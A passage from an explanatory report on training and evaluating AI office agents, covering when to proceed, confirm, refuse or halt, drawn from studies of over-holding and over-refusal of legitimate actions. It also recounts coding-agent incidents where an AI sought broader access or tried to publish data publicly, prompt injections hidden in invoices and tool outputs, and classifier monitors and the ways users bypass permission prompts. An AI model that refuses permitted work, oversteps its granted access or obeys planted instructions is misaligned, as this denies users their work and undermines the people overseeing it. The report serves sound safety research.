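| **Training covers the cell** | The designer can see whether the training worked | The training may have failed without anyone noticing |
| **Training misses the cell** | The designer may see failures and can write examples | The agent hasn't practised and nobody has checked |

The two audits should use the same grid, so the designer can compare them cell by cell. She shouldn't fill a gap in the training pool with cases from the benchmark, because the benchmark would then partly measure whether the agent remembers them.

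Published collections are easy to audit. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, released 10,796 records of a research assistant built by the chip company NVIDIA. Each record covers one complete run, in which the assistant gathers material and writes a report.

| Part of the collection | Without defences | With defences | Extra attacks | Harmless runs |
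|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2,596 | 2,600 | 400 | 200 |
| Content safety | 2,200 | 2,200 | 400 | 200 |

Only 400 of the runs, or about 4%, are harmless requests, and the rest are attacks. Ghosh and colleagues recognise other dangers, such as an agent that cancels a doctor's appointment when a user asks it to plan the day efficiently, but neither part of the collection is built around benign requests executed unsafely. All the runs also come from one system that writes reports, so they would provide few examples of payments for an assistant that pays invoices. Many attacks were recorded both with and without defences, so the number of different scenarios is probably well below 10,796. Most of the collection would fall into a few cells of the office grid.

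An auditor should count the examples used in the training run, since filtering can empty cells that previously had examples. The Shanghai team says it has released all the models and datasets for AgentDoG 1.5. To train its judges, the team used influence functions, which estimate how much each example contributes to a model's performance, and kept only about 1,000 examples. The judges did well, and using so few examples saves a lot of computing. But if half of those examples were unsafe, they could fill at most about 500 of the original 1,120 cells. A method that keeps the most useful examples overall may also drop the only two examples in a rare cell, especially if it measures usefulness on data where that cell hardly appears.

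Outsiders usually can't audit a commercial agent's training data. OpenAI's published account of Operator, for example, gives test scores but not the training examples or how they divide among categories. Developers have reasons to keep the data secret, since a collection of planted instructions is useful to attackers and some examples may contain customers' data. Testing the finished agent can't replace the audit, because an agent may do well in a cell without having seen any examples from it, or badly despite having seen hundreds.

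A developer could publish a table of the number of training scenarios for each source and harm without revealing any attack or customer data. An outsider could then see, for example, that a pool of 50,000 examples has 30,000 about planted instructions and none about an assistant that pays the wrong person by mistake. The developer would also have to publish the category definitions and how often two people agreed when applying them, or the counts would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

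## Setting the right behaviour for each combination

After finding a combination with no training examples, a designer still has to decide what behaviour new examples should show. The agent could carry out the request, ask somebody, decline or stop, and an example that shows the wrong choice teaches the agent to make it.

### Four behaviours and two variants

| Target behaviour | What the agent does | Example |
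|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Carries out the action without asking | Pays an invoice that matches an order |
| Confirm | Describes the action and waits for an answer from someone entitled to give one | Asks which of two Danas should get the file |
| Refuse | Declines the action, explains why and offers any harmless part of the task | Won't send the customer file to the salesman's private address |
| Halt | Ends the run, leaves everything as it is and tells somebody | Stops paying invoices because several suppliers' bank details changed overnight |

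An agent that refuses an action can carry on with the rest of the task, whereas an agent that halts stops all work. Two common cases call for variants of proceeding and halting. If the agent meets an injected instruction, it ignores the instruction and proceeds with the user's task. If it has made a mistake, it halts, reports what it did and repairs the damage if it safely can.

Some designers divide the choices more finely. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven responses for a program that checks an agent's business commitments: allow, monitor, require evidence, escalate, pause, deny and roll back. Monitoring is a way of proceeding, while requiring evidence and escalating are ways of confirming. Denial is reserved for commitments that nobody may make, because even a senior colleague's approval wouldn't make them acceptable. That suggests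 an agent should ask for confirmation when the person who would answer could authorise the action, and refuse when that person couldn't.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action causes a loss L that nobody can recover. If the agent goes ahead, the average loss is pL. If it asks first, the user spends c in time and delay, and the wrong action never happens as long as she answers correctly. Asking is therefore better when

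pL > c

Suppose c is $1, roughly the value of a minute of somebody's time, and p is 0.02. If the assistant might book the wrong meeting room and lose a $20 deposit, pL is $0.40, which is less than c, so it should go ahead. If it might send $5,000 to the wrong account and the money can't be recovered, pL is $100, so it should ask. The break-even loss is $50. If the firm will notice a mistaken $5,000 payment in time to cancel it for a $20 fee, the loss is only $20, so reversibility can matter more than the amount.

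For large losses, the rule hardly depends on p. With $5,000 at stake, asking is better whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 5,000, and an agent can't reliably tell one in 5,000 from one in 50,000. A designer can have the agent ask for confirmation before any type of action that could lose thousands of dollars, and use the agent's estimate of p only for mid-sized losses.

The agent should also check what it can before asking anyone. Looking up Priya in the staff list takes one tool call, which costs far less than a dollar of the manager's time.

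The assumption that the user answers correctly matters a great deal. If she stops a wrong action only with probability q, asking costs c + p(1 − q)L, and it beats proceeding when

pqL > c

With q = 0.5, the break-even loss doubles to $100. (She may also turn down an action that was fine, which makes asking more expensive still.)

### Whose answer counts

The source of the danger affects q, so four cases with the same $5,000 loss can need different behaviour.

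If an employee tells the assistant to pay her for a fake invoice, she will say yes when it asks her to confirm. Then q is zero, and asking her won't prevent the loss, however large. The assistant has to refuse or ask someone else.

A manager who tells an agent to "pay all open invoices" doesn't want to pay one of them twice. If two invoices look like duplicates, she can check them and give a useful answer, so asking her to confirm works.

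Asking the manager to confirm would also work when an invoice contains hidden instructions to make a second payment, since she never wanted that payment. But the assistant doesn't need to ask, because instructions in an invoice have no authority and ignoring them loses nothing. It should ask only if it can't tell whether the instruction came from her, for example because she forwarded a message with the words "please deal with this".

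The agent's own mistakes are harder to handle. A question that shows the amount would let the manager spot an extra zero, but the agent asks only if it suspects a mistake, and an agent that has misread an invoice may not suspect one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents of this kind with the company's own coding agent. In one, someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, and it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A separate model that reviews Claude Code's actions stopped both. Training examples for agent error should therefore show the agent making a check at a fixed point, such as comparing the amount with the invoice before every payment, whether or not it suspects a mistake.

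### The office grid, filled in

| Risk source | Privacy harm | Financial harm | Data destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Refuse to send the customer file to a private address | Don't pay; pass the invoice to someone other than the employee | Refuse, and tell whoever manages the drive |
| Benign request executed unsafely | Send the brochures without the customer file, and mention it | Pay the other invoices; confirm the possible duplicate | Clear the other folders; ask someone authorised about the tax records |
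| Injected instruction | Ignore the sentence, finish the summary and mention it | Ignore the hidden text, hold that invoice and pay the others | Ignore the comment, finish the task and mention it |
| Agent error | Check the address first; if the file has gone, stop and report | Check the amount first; if it was wrong, stop, report and cancel the payment if possible | Check the folder first; if it has gone, stop, report and restore it if the drive keeps versions |

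Several of these cells are debatable. In the top row, the assistant can't see motives. The salesman might work from home, and the employee might be owed a genuine reimbursement. The behaviours have to depend on things the assistant can see, such as where a file is going and who receives the money. Sending an employee's own invoice to a second person makes sense whether or not the invoice is a sham, and an honest employee only has a short wait. The training scenario should include the evidence, such as a company rule about private addresses, or the assistant may learn to guess at people's intentions.

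Telling the drive's manager about the dismissed clerk is also debatable, since an agent that reports people on suspicion can hurt innocent people. But here the clerk has asked the agent to destroy the firm's property, and the report goes only to the firm.

The printer has no use for the customer file in the brochure folder, so the assistant can leave it out and send the rest without asking. It would have a better reason to ask if the folder held a price list with clients' names in it.

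An agent should usually ignore an injected instruction and finish the task, but it should hold the invoice with hidden text. A supplier who hides commands in an invoice is dishonest or has been hacked, so the visible amount and bank details may also be false. Holding the invoice delays payment by a day, while paying it could lose the whole amount. Summarizing a poisoned email is much less risky because it moves no money.

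It's better for the assistant to finish the task and then mention the comment than to ask the manager whether to follow the planted instruction. Asking would put the attacker's request in front of her with the assistant's apparent backing, and she might agree if she's in a hurry. If a colleague wrote the comment for a good reason, she can still act on it afterwards.

Whether an agent should repair its own mistakes is contested, because an agent that has just made one may make another. Ash was trying to fix something when it reset a mail account, as were the agents that retried payments and paid twice. The assistant should therefore repair an error only if it can undo it exactly and has the authority to do so. It may restore a folder from the drive's earlier versions, but the manager should decide whether to write to the stranger who received the file.

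Designers have few published examples to follow for this row. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described tool access, but only two clearly described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

### Holding work that somebody had already cleared

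*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests how well models choose between acting and holding back. Each of its 106 scenarios stops just before an agent commits to an action. The model gets the request, the proposed action and evidence such as policies, signatures and audit records, then chooses whether to go ahead. Asking, requesting approval and escalating all count as holding back. The models use no tools, so the test measures their judgement of a described action rather than their behaviour as agents.

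The grid covers 30 configurations of models from several companies, with five trials per scenario. By the benchmark's labels, models should go ahead in 56 scenarios and hold in 50. Based on each model's majority answer in each scenario, the models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed (471 of 1,677) and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held (15 of 1,500).

Some scenarios are based on well-known incidents, and 13 "mirrors" resemble these incidents but reverse the evidence. In one incident, an agent has to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the calculation unlawful. All 30 configurations held off. In its mirror, the agent has to send one notice for 2,840 Australian dollars, and separate services have signed off the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Only six configurations correctly went ahead. Overall, the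 models were right in 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors.

The models may be reacting to a resemblance instead of the evidence, but this is uncertain because the results depend on the labels. Serdar and Mertayak also had three people label the scenarios, and the majority agreed with the official label in 87.7% of cases. When they rescored the models with the majority's labels, the gap between incidents and mirrors shrank from 35 points to about four, and wrong holds rose to 41.1%. In another check, they left out 17 scenarios in which a keyword search had added a risk flag by mistake or by inference, and wrong holds fell to 19.4%. The models look overcautious under every set of labels, but the size and cause of the problem are unclear. The scenarios that call for action may also be harder.

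The rate applies to difficult cases. The models were right 99.5% of the time on 25 routine control scenarios, so an office assistant wouldn't hold a quarter of its ordinary work.

A preference for holding isn't necessarily a mistake either. Wrong holds outnumbered wrong approvals by 31 to 1. If each wrong hold costs a dollar, the two kinds of error cost the same in total when a wrong approval loses an average of $31, and many actions at work could lose much more. A hold costs more if it is a refusal, because then the work doesn't get done. The score treats a brief question and a flat refusal alike, so it doesn't show how much the caution costs.

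Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model in the test, from 58.5% to 76.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the best score, 92.8%, with minimal reasoning and fell to 83.4% with more.

When a request is vague, agents often make the opposite mistake and go too far. Serdar and Mertayak compare their results with UnderSpecBench, which gives coding agents incomplete instructions and checks what they do. In that benchmark, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, for example by acting on the wrong target. The row for benign requests therefore needs pairs of similar examples, one in which the request is really ambiguous and the agent asks, and one in which the evidence resolves the ambiguity and the agent goes ahead.

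### Agents that may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested giving agents the option to quit a task. They ran 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 tasks, in which a well-meaning user leaves out something important. The first prompt didn't mention quitting, the second told the agent that it could quit at any time, and the third told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. The evaluator scored safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

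Just offering the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. The strict prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the models differed widely.

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, strict prompt | Tasks it quit | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | −0.06 |
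| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% | +0.03 |

One user asked an agent to withdraw all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. Without the option to quit, the agent sent everything to the first one. With the option, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. Under the strict prompt, it stopped and asked which address he meant.

These results are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look, because an agent that stops before taking any action automatically gets the top safety score. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72% of tasks at random at the start and handled the rest as before, it would have averaged about 2.45, more than it actually scored. Random quitting would also have raised GPT-4o's score, to 2.11. Of the three, only GPT-5 did better than random quitting, which would have given it about 1.93.

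The tasks were also chosen for their hidden hazards, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent under the strict prompt would abandon ordinary work. Most models' helpfulness scores started at around 1 or less, so they couldn't fall much either. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, seeking permission and stopping. The Bitcoin agent in effect asked a question, which was the right behaviour for that cell because stopping without one would have left the user to work out what had gone wrong.

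### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and by August they approved 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts.

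Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer on a real project, and the result favours a product that Anthropic sells. But even if people refused three times as often when working on their own code, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

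The ask-or-act rule can use these figures instead of assuming that answers are correct. With p = 0.02 and c = $1, the break-even loss rises from $50 to about $370 at q = 0.136 and to $1,000 at q = 0.05, so asking about the $5,000 payment is still worthwhile.

Asking about small things also makes the important questions less useful. Suppose the assistant asks about 50 actions that could each lose $60. Each question costs $1 and pL is $1.20, so the questions are worth asking if the manager answers perfectly. If she stops only 17% of mistakes, each question saves about 20 cents, and the 50 questions waste about $40. If she then tires as the testers did, her chance of stopping a mistaken $5,000 payment falls from 17% to 5%, and the saving from that question falls from $17 to $5.

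Users also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, so not all of this is carelessness. It also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

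The same habit seems to develop in code review. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use and inline comments fell by 22%. However, improvements in the code could also explain both changes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their agents

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec treated misunderstanding a task differently from understanding it but carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To avoid mistakes in execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. This distinction fits the office grid fairly well, because asking a question helps with the two Danas but seldom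 with a misplaced zero. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world effects, though users can now waive the principle on side effects.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's "auto mode", the mode in which interactive sessions now start, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

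The Model Spec relies on the model to notice its own doubt, which is hard for an agent that has made a confident mistake. The classifier looks at the kind of action, as the ask-or-act rule recommends for large losses. The comparison isn't exact, because the Model Spec covers a range of models and Anthropic's pages cover one product. OpenAI also has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex.

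In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the total to 943, and they would have had to answer all the other prompts too.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible, because the classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an outside firm, designed to defeat it.

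### Questions that inform nobody

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. But a plan gives them something they can judge, which a single command often doesn't.

A training example should therefore show a good question as well as the decision to ask. If the agent asks only "May I continue?", the manager doesn't know what is at risk. The agent should explain what she could lose and offer a safe alternative, for example: "The folder Old 2019 holds the only copy of the tax records, and the drive keeps no earlier versions. Should I archive it or leave it where it is?"

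When an agent asks a person for a decision, a poor summary can make the question useless even if the person reads it carefully. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an AI agent working in insurance finds three separate reasons for concern about a property, condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends cover. A junior underwriter relies on the summary and approves the case without the authority to do so.

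Shi and DiFranzo argue that attention should go to the moments before changes that are hard to reverse, and that a checkpoint after a payment records consent too late. A question can also come too early, because circumstances may change after approval. In another of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, an agent approves a claim for $4,800, just below the $5,000 limit for senior review, and a new estimate raises it to $7,200 before the money goes out. In their replay of 42 scripted cases, a system that watched for changes like this found 15 approvals that had become invalid, while the comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals. The assistant should treat an approval as covering only the amount, recipient and circumstances described in the request, and ask again if any of them changes.

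## Whether training on one risk source protects against the others

Suppose a designer has trained her agent to refuse the salesman who wants the customer file. She then has to decide whether it needs separate training on the supplier's planted message. Her reduced grid has six risk sources: the office grid's four, one for false information and malicious tools, and one for instructions planted in tool descriptions. Each source has 40 cells, so at 20 examples per cell it takes 800 of her 6,000 trajectories. If training on one source also protects against others, she can leave some of those cells nearly empty. If it doesn't, the agent will have had no practice with any source whose row she leaves empty.

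There are reasons to expect either result. Preventing the four leaks seems to require different skills. To refuse the salesman, the assistant has to recognise a bad request. To ignore the supplier's message, it has to distrust text it reads while working. To send the file to the right Priya, it has to check its own work. An agent could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

But the assistant would have stopped all four leaks if it had checked each email's recipient and attachments just before sending it. It would have found the salesman's private address, the customer file among the brochures, the unknown outsider and the stranger who isn't Priya. An agent that learned this check from the salesman's case might use it in the others, but it would still have to learn what to do next, because the right response is different in each case.

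### Leaving one source out

To test directly whether training on some risk sources protects against others, a designer can train one version of a model on every source and several more versions that each leave out a different source. The designer then tests each version on all the sources, including any left out of its training, and on ordinary tasks.

For a source s, let F₀ be the agent's failure rate before safety training, F_all the rate after training on every source, and F₋ₛ the rate after training on every source except s. The share of the protection that carries over is

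T = (F₀ − F₋ₛ) / (F₀ − F_all)

Suppose an agent obeys planted instructions 40% of the time before training, 5% after full training, and 12% after training on every source except planted instructions. Then T is (40 − 12)/(40 − 5), or 0.8, and the designer would need few examples of planted instructions. If T were near 0, she would need training data specific to planted instructions. A negative T means that training on the other sources made the agent more likely to obey them. When full training barely helps, the denominator is small and T can take almost any value, so she should also look at the three rates.

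The tests on ordinary tasks matter because an agent that rarely uses its tools will look safe against every source. The tests on the sources the agent trained on show whether adding one kind of example weakened what it had learned from another. The designer should replace the omitted examples with ordinary tasks, so that every version trains on the same amount of data. Training also involves chance, so she should repeat each run. With the six sources in her reduced grid, she would train seven versions three times each, for a total of 21 runs. The number of runs may be why complete tests of this kind are hard to find.

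Comparing how finished models rank on different benchmarks takes less work than the experiment but can't replace it, because developers trained the models on different and mostly unpublished data. This would be true even if there were no doubts about Li and colleagues' figures.

### Training against users and tools

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to resist threats from both users and tools.

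They sorted user requests into three classes. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation of "sensitive" ones, such as an honest request to delete a folder. They sorted tools in the same way. A malicious tool returns text with hidden instructions, which count as injected instructions in the office grid. A language model wrote 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs for training.

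The agent practised in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated tools. Whenever it wrote a tool call, the sandbox paused the agent, checked that the tool existed, ran the call and returned the result. If the agent asked for confirmation, the sandbox answered yes or no at random.

The reward is a product, so a zero in any part cancels the rest. One factor checks the format, for example whether the agent ended its answer properly. The other depends on the case. For a malicious request, the agent earns the reward only if it calls no tool and clearly refuses. A trained classifier judges the refusal, because some early versions avoided the formal tool call but still tried to use the tool. For a sensitive request or a malicious tool output, the case factor is

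R = format × 1[C and ((y = 1 and A) or (y = 0 and not A))]

where C means that the agent asked for confirmation, y is the sandbox's answer (1 for yes), A means that the agent went ahead, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This rule makes sense for deleting a folder but is doubtful for planted instructions. If the random answer is yes, the agent is rewarded for doing what the attacker wanted. The tests also count a request for confirmation as a success. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so the score greatly overstates the safety of an agent that passes on an attacker's request for approval.

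Sha and colleagues trained one version on user threats alone and another on both. The user-only version is a leave-one-out test for tools.

| Test | Model | No safety training | User threats only | Users and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, ordinary attacks (lower is safer) | 7B | 36.8 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| | 14B | 12.4 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| InjecAgent, strengthened attacks (lower is safer) | 7B | 54.2 | 32.8 | 17.6 |
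| | 14B | 43.6 | 34.2 | 1.2 |
| Their own malicious-tool test (higher is safer) | 7B | 0 | 44.8 | 92.5 |
| | 14B | 0 | 10.9 | 94.6 |
| ASB, threats from users (higher is safer) | 7B | 15.3 | 69.9 | 50.1 |
| | 14B | 31.9 | 88.8 | 43.5 |
| BFCL, correct tool use (higher is better) | 7B | 95.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| | 14B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

The unprotected models score 36.8 and 12.4 on InjecAgent, where lower is better. The paper's text gives their score as 15.3, which is the 7B model's score on ASB. The text also reports substantial gains on InjecAgent from user-only training. This is true for the 7B model, but ordinary attacks succeeded against the 14B model about four times as often after user-only training as before.

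The share of protection that carried over, T, depends on the model and the test. Against strengthened attacks, T is about 0.58 for the 7B model and 0.22 for the 14B model. On the malicious-tool test it is 0.48 and 0.11. Against ordinary attacks it is 1.19 and −4.1, but these values are unreliable because full training changed the scores by less than ten points. The 14B model's jump from 12.4 to 51.4 after user-only training is still far too large to be noise in the test. Perhaps that training taught the model to use tools more readily, including when an attacker asked. Each figure may also come from a single training run, and a second run could give different results.

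Training on both sources gave the best results against tools in five of the six comparisons among these three versions, but it weakened the protection against users. On ASB, the 14B model's score fell from 88.8 to 43.5, only 12 points above the model with no safety training. Sha and colleagues' own test of malicious users did not show this drop, with scores of 97.3 before and 99.2 after, probably because its prompts resemble the training prompts. It's unclear which benchmark ASB is, because the paper calls it Agent SafetyBench but cites Agent Security Bench, a different benchmark.

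#### The cost in usefulness

Sha and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't significantly reduce general performance, but their results only partly support this. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right values. Joint training lowered the 7B model's score on it by 4 points and the 14B model's by 28. On a second version, BFCL-Live, the scores fell by 20 and 33 points. On Sha and colleagues' own test of useful work, the 7B model rose from 56 to 92.5 and the 14B model from 75 to 94.6. The BFCL results deserve more trust because the benchmark comes from outside the study.

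A different defence, prompt guarding, shows why the usefulness test is necessary. It cut successful attacks on the 14B model to 0.1 on InjecAgent, lower than for any trained version, but the model then scored only 4.3 on the test of useful work.

The experiment has no version trained on tool threats alone, so it can't show whether training on planted instructions helps an agent refuse malicious users. It also can't show whether training on other risks helps with sensitive requests, because the training for both versions included such requests.

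### The same attack in a different place

Attackers can put the same words in several places, so testing an agent on the same attack in each place shows more cleanly whether it has learned to distrust the content or only where to expect it. *TRACER* (2026) reports on models trained to resist malicious follow-up messages. When the same attacks arrived as retrieved documents, their success rate rose from 18% to 53%. The wording hadn't changed, so the models must have learned something tied to the follow-up message, which is good evidence that resisting attacks in follow-up messages and in retrieved documents are separate skills.

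The proposed remedy is to vary where the attack appears during training. For a model with 3 billion parameters solving school maths problems, this reduced the success rate of attacks in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1%, and the model still solved 78% to 82% of the problems when there was no attack. The effect may differ in size for an office assistant, because handling payments and emails is very different from solving maths problems.

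Other results are more encouraging, but they concern transfer within one risk source, injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that trained only on instruction-following examples, with no agent trajectories, and was then very robust in multi-step agent tasks. The training examples probably placed the attack inside data, as when an attack appears in a web page or an email. If so, the robustness transferred because the position of the attack stayed the same, even though the tasks became longer.

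*ToolHazard* (2026) holds out some attack strategies from training, as a designer could hold out risk sources. It trained an agent on three ways of wrapping a planted instruction and tested it on three others. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time, down from 37.2%, and training on all six did only slightly better. A designer can reasonably conclude that the training data doesn't need an example of every known wording. But 26.9% is still high, and the result doesn't show whether the training protects against malicious users.

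### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Developers of chat models have large collections of written refusals, and it would save a lot of work if these also taught agents not to act on harmful requests. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse in text also avoid forbidden tool calls. They gave forbidden requests in six fields, such as finance and law, to six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They counted a gap whenever a model refused in its final message but had already made a forbidden tool call.

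All six models sometimes refused a request but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs, even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorised. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with about 7% of Claude's.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because the benchmark counts any use of most of its data tools as forbidden. An agent that opens the customer file and then refuses to tell the salesman what is in it would count as a gap. That is a privacy failure, but a much smaller one than sending the file. Most forbidden calls came with no refusal. With a neutral prompt, the open model GLM-4.7 made forbidden calls in 77% of runs and refused in text in 7%.

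Cartagena and Teixeira say that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls. Their results show that a finished model can be safe in its text but unsafe in its tool calls, though they didn't train any models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven open models, each on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They then gave the models 296 new harmful requests, each with a web address that the agent could open with a tool.

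In three of the models, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and they still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. So written refusals can teach an agent not to take an action. But these models had originally opened the page for 70% to 90% of harmful requests, so many harmful calls remained. The other four runs didn't give a clear answer because two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled tool calls, and one used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one run per model and call the result a pilot.

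Their measurements also show why a tester has to check both the tool call and the text. Before this training, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. It opened the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful. The tool in these tests only reads web pages, so we can't tell from them whether written refusals would also stop a payment.

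### What harmless training does to safety

Training an agent on ordinary work, such as filling in forms and writing code, also affects its safety. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless web and coding tasks and then measured how often they carried out harmful tasks.

| Model | Harmless web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
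|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models became more dangerous. Hahm and colleagues found the same for two closed models on coding tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, went from completing 50.2% of the harmful tasks to 77.8%. (The exact figures for Llama are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 76.2% harmful tasks completed for what appears to be the same trained model.)

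Part of the change that Hahm and colleagues describe as a loss of alignment is probably a gain in skill. Before training, the models could barely use a website, so they failed at harmful and harmless tasks alike. After training, Qwen refused more often but completed four times as many harmful tasks, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. Llama's refusals fell by 24 points and its harmful task completions rose by 38 points, so fewer refusals could explain at most about two thirds of the rise.

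The designer should therefore measure safety again after every round of ordinary training, since an agent that seemed safe may only have lacked the skill to complete harmful tasks. The trained Llama model could still refuse in some cases. When Hahm and colleagues made it begin its answers with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell by more than half. They then searched automatically for better opening words, which raised refusals with an average loss of only 1.8% on ordinary tasks.

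Safety learned from agent tasks may hold up better under further training than refusals learned in conversation. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models for safety on tasks from ToolEmu, where nobody is trying to cause harm, and then trained them to be helpful. On average, the models kept 84% of the safety gain. The two studies differ in their models, data and training methods, so the comparison is loose, but such a difference would make sense.

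### One check for several sources

If one habit can protect against several sources of risk, it makes sense to train that habit directly. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* with a method called MOSAIC. Before each action, the agent writes a plan. It may then write a safety check, which considers possible harm, irreversible effects, changed permissions and anything suspicious in the latest tool result. The agent learns for itself when a check is worth writing. It then calls a tool, answers or refuses, and refusing is treated as an action like any other.

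During training, the agent attempts each task four times. Another language model acts as a judge, comparing every pair of attempts and picking the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie. Comparing attempts lets the judge rank an agent that refuses at once above one that follows a planted instruction for several steps and then stops. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% when Agarwal and colleagues scored each attempt separately.

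They trained on Agent-SafetyBench and tested on other benchmarks. The table shows how three models handled direct injections (in the user's prompt) and indirect injections (in tool results) before and after training.

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Direct injections that succeed | Indirect injections that succeed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 13% → 15% |
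| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 43% → 19% |

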